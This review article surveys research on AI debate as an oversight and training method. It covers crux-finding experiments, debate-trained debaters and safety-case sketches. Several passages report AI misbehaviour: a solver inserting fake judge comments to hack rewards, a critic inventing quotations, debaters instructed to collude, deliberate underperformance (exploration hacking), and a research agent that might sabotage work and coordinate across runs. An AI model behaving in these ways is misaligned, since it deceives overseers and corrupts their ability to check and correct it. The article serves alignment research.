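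In the experiment that came closest to testing bad behaviour, one model was told to flatter the other and reach agreement quickly. Accuracy on 126 GPQA questions stayed at 67 to 68 percent. This is only slightly reassuring, because the model was not told to defend an answer it knew was wrong.

Disagreement Resolution is better suited to getting answers from models that a developer already trusts than to supervising models that might deceive. To do both, a developer could have a third model attack the first two models' shared conclusions before the judge decides.

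### Whether models can name their own cruxes

Sabien thinks people can save time by telling each other their cruxes because they have a huge advantage in knowing the structure of their own beliefs. Language models may not have this advantage. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which questions its own forecasts will disagree on. The paper counts such a question as a crux if a different answer could have changed the conclusion.

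Their main test used 59 games from the American college basketball tournament. For each game, the small model gpt-5.4-nano wrote nine forecasts. Each one drew on one of three scouting reports about each team. The researchers then had the model look for cruxes in three ways:

- **In advance.** The model read all the scouting reports, but none of the forecasts, and named uncertain facts that would divide reasonable analysts and could change the predicted winner.
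- **From one forecast.** The model read a single finished forecast and listed the premises it depended on.
- **From many forecasts.** The model compared every pair of forecasts, 36 pairs for each game, and listed the factual questions on which they took opposite sides.

Many of the questions differed only in wording, so the researchers had another model score how closely they matched and grouped them by score. They then counted how many groups contained both a crux named in advance and one found by comparing forecasts. If the two sets had been random samples from the same list, about 39 percent of the groups would have contained both. Only 13.4 percent did, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their expected figures.

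For the Iowa State-Kentucky game, the model predicted that one crux would be whether free throws became a decisive factor. When it compared the forecasts, it found that one crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Reading one forecast worked better than predicting in advance, but still missed many cruxes. In the basketball test, the cruxes from a single forecast matched only 28.6 percent of those found by comparing many forecasts, and 18.8 percent of the groups contained both kinds, compared with an expected 25.1 percent. Reber and colleagues also found fewer matches than expected for cruxes named in advance on 15 questions about politics, business and other subjects from the forecasting site Metaculus. In that test, 39.9 percent of the groups contained both cruxes named in advance and cruxes found by comparing forecasts, compared with an expected 70.9 percent.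 But the model naming cruxes in advance wasn't given the web searches behind the forecasts, so it had less information. On the same questions, the cruxes from a single forecast matched about as often as expected.

The models also showed almost no special knowledge of themselves. When the researchers mixed gpt-5.4-nano with an open model, each was only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes in its own forecasts than those in the other's.

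Part of the mismatch may reflect how the test worked rather than a failure of insight. Two forecasts could differ over a statistic because one scouting report mentioned it and another didn't. In basketball, 91 percent of the cruxes found by comparison stated a specific value, but only 32 percent of those named in advance did. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the actual and expected overlap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points. They also chose the matching rules by checking them against another language model's decisions rather than people's. That sample contained only three matches between a predicted crux and a discovered one, so nobody knows how accurately the rules detect the matches that determine the result.

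More importantly, the study didn't test whether a crux moves a forecast. Researchers could test this by telling the model the answer to the question it named and seeing whether its probability changed. Reber and colleagues gave every crux equal weight, so a model that missed ten trivial disagreements would score worse than one that missed the single question on which everything depended. They describe another new benchmark, CruxBench, which measures movement in a prediction market rather than in the model's own forecast. The best model's cruxes scored 0.016 bits of information, while picking a moment at random scored 0.007.

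These results count against asking each model for its cruxes and then comparing the lists, which is one of the ways Sabien recommends to find a double crux. They count less against Disagreement Resolution, in which the models read each other's reasoning before listing their conflicts. Comparing finished forecasts cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents for all 36 pairs in a game, not counting the forecasts themselves. A developer could use this comparison to give a judge a list of claims to check without asking the models to agree on anything. Like a debate, though, the list would miss any false belief that all the forecasts share.

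## Training models by debate and what a safety argument would need

Most debate experiments test whether a judge decides better after reading a debate. The debaters are usually ordinary models following a prompt, and the verdict doesn't change how they behave later. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which the verdicts are rewards that shape the model's behavior.

Debate can help a judge and still be a poor source of rewards for training. Suppose one debate in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge. In a test, this lowers the judge's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. But training rewards the trick, so the model uses it more often, and it may eventually appear in nearly every answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of reward labels but didn't train a model on them. In his 2024 talk *Empirical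 Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that research had so far made supervisors more accurate, when the aim is to make the models more accurate.

### Debaters that practised on stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can improve a judge's accuracy. In the only earlier attempt they knew of, Radhakrishnan found no significant gain in 2023. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to imitate debates by people and GPT-4, then had it practise by debating itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see.

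In each practice debate, one side was the learner. On each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate split into two branches. Each side had two turns, so this gave three pairs of speeches to compare, one from the first turn and two from the second. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the learner's answer, averaged over all the branches that followed that speech.

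The model learned from these pairs through a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Ordinary DPO records only which output was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches scored *r*₀ and *r*₁, the target probability of preferring the first was

σ(7*r*₀ − 7*r*₁), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

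If one speech left the judge 70 percent confident and the other 50 percent, the target was 80 percent. If the figures were 52 and 50 percent, the target was only about 53 percent, so near ties taught the model very little.

Training raised the model's estimated win rate against the other versions from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were right. Consultants also convinced the judge more often, 50 percent of the time instead of 36, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

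The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the stories than before. The consultants quoted less, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the judge, without giving it any special training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, probably because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

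These results are encouraging, but extra quotations would help any judge who can't see the story. The experimenters also assigned the positions, so the model learned to argue better for whichever answer it received and had no chance to learn to choose the right one.

### Labels for a stronger model

Debate can also supply training labels for a model that doesn't take part. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it will outperform the weaker model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a version for science questions in which two helper models argue for and against an answer over several rounds. The weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer right or wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels.

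According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by Lang, Huang and Li, trains the weak supervisor too, using material from the strong debaters. This could make it a better supervisor, but it also lets the stronger models influence the system that is supposed to check them. Kenton and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 experiment by keeping the judge fixed.

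### Rewarding a model with a weaker judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate training improves a model's own answers. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

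The judge saw only Alice's solution in the baseline but also saw Bob's criticism in debate. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training by debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The two-point gain is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Also, only one run trained on correct answers.

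The difference after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy levelled off with Bob but fell without him, even as her rewards kept rising. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so they need a method that doesn't make the model worse if they continue.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones scores 0.58. A judge who accepts 74 right solutions but rejects only one wrong one scores 0.08, despite being 75 percent accurate. In the experiment, the judge's coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

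In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but didn't develop the same hacking behaviour.

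Part of the difference might come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the delay in reward hacking was due to Bob. Preliminary debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, which suggests that Bob needs to adapt as Alice does.

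Letting the judge choose between two solutions without a critic didn't help either. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

The judge's weaknesses also seem easier to learn than mathematics. With only a fifth of the training data, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick can fool a judge on many problems, while each mathematical skill applies to fewer. A model could therefore learn to cheat widely from a small number of problems where cheating works.

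### Forgetting how to catch lies

Self-play could cycle if honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies and lying wins debates again. A steady win rate doesn't rule this out, because both players may be changing at the same rate.

Kenton and colleagues therefore played versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later Alices did better against the same Bob until about 40 percent of the way through training, while later Bobs did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25 percent. After that, the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

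But Alice still got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so Bob always had errors to practise on. The experiment didn't reach the point where errors become rare and forgetting is a greater danger.

Keeping old debates in the training data might help prevent cycles. Before their second round of DPO, Arnesen and colleagues combined the new comparisons with those from the first round, then restarted training from the model that had been trained only to imitate debates. This should help preserve what the model learned against earlier opponents, but they ran only two rounds, too few to show whether it prevents cycles.

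### An advantage for the critic

Even when both debaters are copies of one model, one role may be easier than the other. Bob can fit his criticism to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any criticism he makes. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's criticisms, he won almost every debate with long ones, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If nearly every solution loses, the rewards no longer distinguish Alice's better solutions from her worse ones.

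Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, and Bob could still reason privately at any length. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also leave some mistakes unexposed. Bob kept some bad habits, such as writing in capitals and calling minor flaws catastrophic. The default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because the reward favoured objections.

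Kenton and colleagues don't count Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to make that answer as good as possible. This makes sense as long as his false objections don't teach Alice to write for a gullible judge instead of solving the problem. They describe a similar experiment, on an easier set of problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

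Another remedy is to let Alice reply. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate, and her solutions became nearly as accurate as they had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge. They had also rarely helped in tests of untrained debaters, so the result with the weaker judge is useful evidence that they can matter in training.

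An honest critic may still struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Finding errors therefore seems to have been easier than getting the judge to see them.

### Collusion

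Debaters that care only about winning have no reason to help each other under a zero-sum reward. But two copies of a model with some other shared aim might cooperate to fool the judge, even if one of them loses. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives accurate rewards only if both sides try their hardest to win.

One proposal is to start debate training while a model is still well-behaved enough not to collude, so that training discourages collusion before it starts. Developers could later run full debates with the trained model to check particular outputs. This approach wouldn't help with a model that already colluded when training began.

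In one test, the debaters were instructed to do something close to colluding. Alice was told to give wrong answers, and Bob was told to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice whenever she obeyed. At first Alice sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to get the answer wrong. By the end she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it. Bob continued to invent errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse.

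The researchers call this a relatively mild test because training can easily override a prompt, but might not so easily override an aim a model acquired during earlier training.

### Arguments the model never tries

Exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best arguments so that training never reinforces them, is hard to notice because the debater's performance levels off and developers may conclude that both sides are arguing as well as they can.

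*Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes reasoning models that researchers built to underperform on purpose. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. This makes the danger credible, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to start underperforming on purpose by itself.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) say that developers need "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards. They suggest several ways to look for it:

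- **Keep training one side.** Developers freeze Alice and continue to train Bob. If he can't reduce her reward much, that is evidence against exploration hacking by Alice. The test could fail if Bob, as a copy of the same model, avoids the same arguments.
- **Compare with a trusted model.** Developers take many answers from a model they trust and keep the best. This gives a minimum for how much a more heavily trained model should have explored.
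- **Look inside the model.** Developers make small changes to its internal weights, or analyse their structure, to find out whether some further training would raise its reward sharply.

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) also suggests searching for nearby inputs that make an apparently well-behaved model behave badly. None of these methods yet gives a reliable guarantee. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will require new ways to examine a model's internals.

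### A safety case for an AI research agent

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people a week or two. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The developers need to defend four claims.

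The argument begins with the claim that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its behaviour. This requires a proof that realistic models could play this well and evidence that training has taught them to. Prover-estimator debate supplies part of the proof, but Guan and Hou's small models hardly learned to play it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training levelled off, but at a lower accuracy than the model reached with correct answers. Training would also level off if the model were hiding its best arguments. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap.

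Developers then have to show that a model near equilibrium is rarely wrong. They can't check its answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure has to be right nearly always. Existing proofs support the comparison only for arguments that small errors can't overturn.

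The full procedure could still be wrong. A judge who saw the branches separately wouldn't notice if a word changed meaning between them, and prover-estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that could expose the change. Random human errors should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit biases that the judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. If a model stands in for the human judges, developers also have to show that it isn't misrepresenting the judges' views, perhaps to help the debaters.

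The evidence on judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but gave weaker model judges no comparable benefit in most settings, which they see as a reason for concern about fully automated training. Kenton and colleagues' result is more hopeful, because their weaker judge did improve the model. But a model that gets a quarter of its problems wrong has a much higher error rate than a safety case can accept.

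The agent also has to remain honest after deployment, when it may encounter unfamiliar tasks or detect that training is over. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it, using debates to assess its answers and actions and updating it at regular intervals. They propose this design without experimental results, and a developer would have to show that the updates came soon enough to stop errors from building up.

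Finally, the mistakes that remain must not add up to a disaster. Developers would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage requires and show that the agent can't take that many in one run. A version of the model trained as a checker would also debate the finished paper several times, and people would use the paper only if it passed every time. This part depends on analyzing possible attacks, which nobody has yet done for a real system.

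A low average error rate isn't enough to rule out sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, each run has 1,000 actions, and one action in 1,000 is bad. A typical run then contains one bad action. But over 1,000 runs there are about 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could put ten of them in a single run without changing the average. Developers would therefore need a limit on bad actions within each run. They would also have to stop runs from coordinating. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination harder, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate even without communicating.

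### Why no single error can be disastrous

The plan relies on correcting the agent after it makes mistakes, so it works only if developers can tolerate those mistakes. Suppose one decision can do at most ρ damage, and the agent makes *k* decisions before its next update. With a perfect training signal, its total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*.

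If ρ is £100 and *k* is 100, this expression gives £10 million over a million decisions, or £10 each, and £100 million over 100 million decisions, or £1 each. (The real limit also includes a constant, which these figures leave out.) The average loss therefore shrinks as the agent keeps learning. If debate gives wrong rewards in a fraction ε of cases, this adds a loss of up to ρε per decision, which doesn't shrink.

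The same calculation is useless if a single decision could release a dangerous system or destroy a company, because the average might look excellent until the disaster, and no later update could undo it. A model could also behave well until it recognised a chance to cause one.

Buhl and colleagues say the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. They still see value in the argument because an early, carefully contained system might do research that makes later ones safer. For higher stakes, they suggest having the agent propose many actions and debating them before it carries one out. They doubt this would be enough, and say the whole safety argument "is not strong with current techniques".

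### Telling the truth and doing what people want

Even a perfect method for training truthful models might leave much of alignment unsolved. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects some people's argument that such a method would solve most of it because users could ask a truthful model what it ought to do. He thinks debate could at best reach the conclusions a sufficiently careful person would reach, and that nobody knows how to provide a reward for doing what another person really wants.

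He describes two gaps. One is the specification gap, the difference between what people say and what they want. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut storage costs, and it deletes old backups that she would have wanted to keep. An overseer who knows only her instruction may correctly conclude that the agent followed it. Involving users in training would help, but users value different things, and debaters can't tell which arguments are relevant until they know what a user values.

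The idealization gap is the difference between what people think they want and what they would want after careful thought. A manager might approve deleting backups and regret it later, or an AI might have talked her into it. Developers can't collect the feedback she would give if she were wiser.

Michael proposes experiments in which an AI helps people reflect on a request and rewrite it. They would then judge whether the rewrite was better. He accepts that an AI could manipulate people into preferring the rewrite, so researchers would first have to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.

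Michael's argument shows that alignment requires more than truthfulness, but debate can still be useful. Kenton and colleagues want it mainly to prevent bad rewards from teaching models bad habits. If a coding model earns rewards for tampering with its tests, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that exposes the tampering could prevent this without knowing anything about the user's deeper wishes. Buhl and colleagues also exclude value judgements from their safety case and list how far honesty leads to aligned behaviour as an open problem.

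### Plans and present use

The UK AI Security Institute made debate an early priority for its alignment team, and in 2025 it said it aimed to "dramatically scale up" debate research relevant to superhuman systems. It argued that debate could provide a correct reward for such systems if researchers also solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, secured exploration guarantees and obtained good human judgements. Continued training could then keep the systems sufficiently well-behaved in settings where individual errors do little harm.

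The institute doesn't claim that anyone can make this argument successfully yet. It argues for continuing because the missing pieces are separate problems that different groups can work on at once. Pfau says other oversight methods would face many of the same problems, so the work could be useful even if debate fails. The institute also expects the work to be useful if AI systems end up doing most alignment research, because people will still need to assess what those systems produce.

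Google DeepMind's team plans to try debate on tasks without clear right answers, such as writing and open-ended research. The team could train small models with a small judge, then use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, to estimate whether the small models had improved. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely increasingly on current models to reward the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. The weaknesses of AI judges would then matter more.

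For now, debate training appears to be a research method. Carro and colleagues, summarising the field in October 2026, mention only research experiments. Kenton and colleagues don't say that Google uses debate to train its released models, and none of these 2026 studies reports another developer doing so. However, developers don't disclose everything about their training, so some could be using debate without saying so. Kenton and colleagues mention some practical drawbacks. Debate takes more training steps, complicates the software and may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid the interference but double the memory required.
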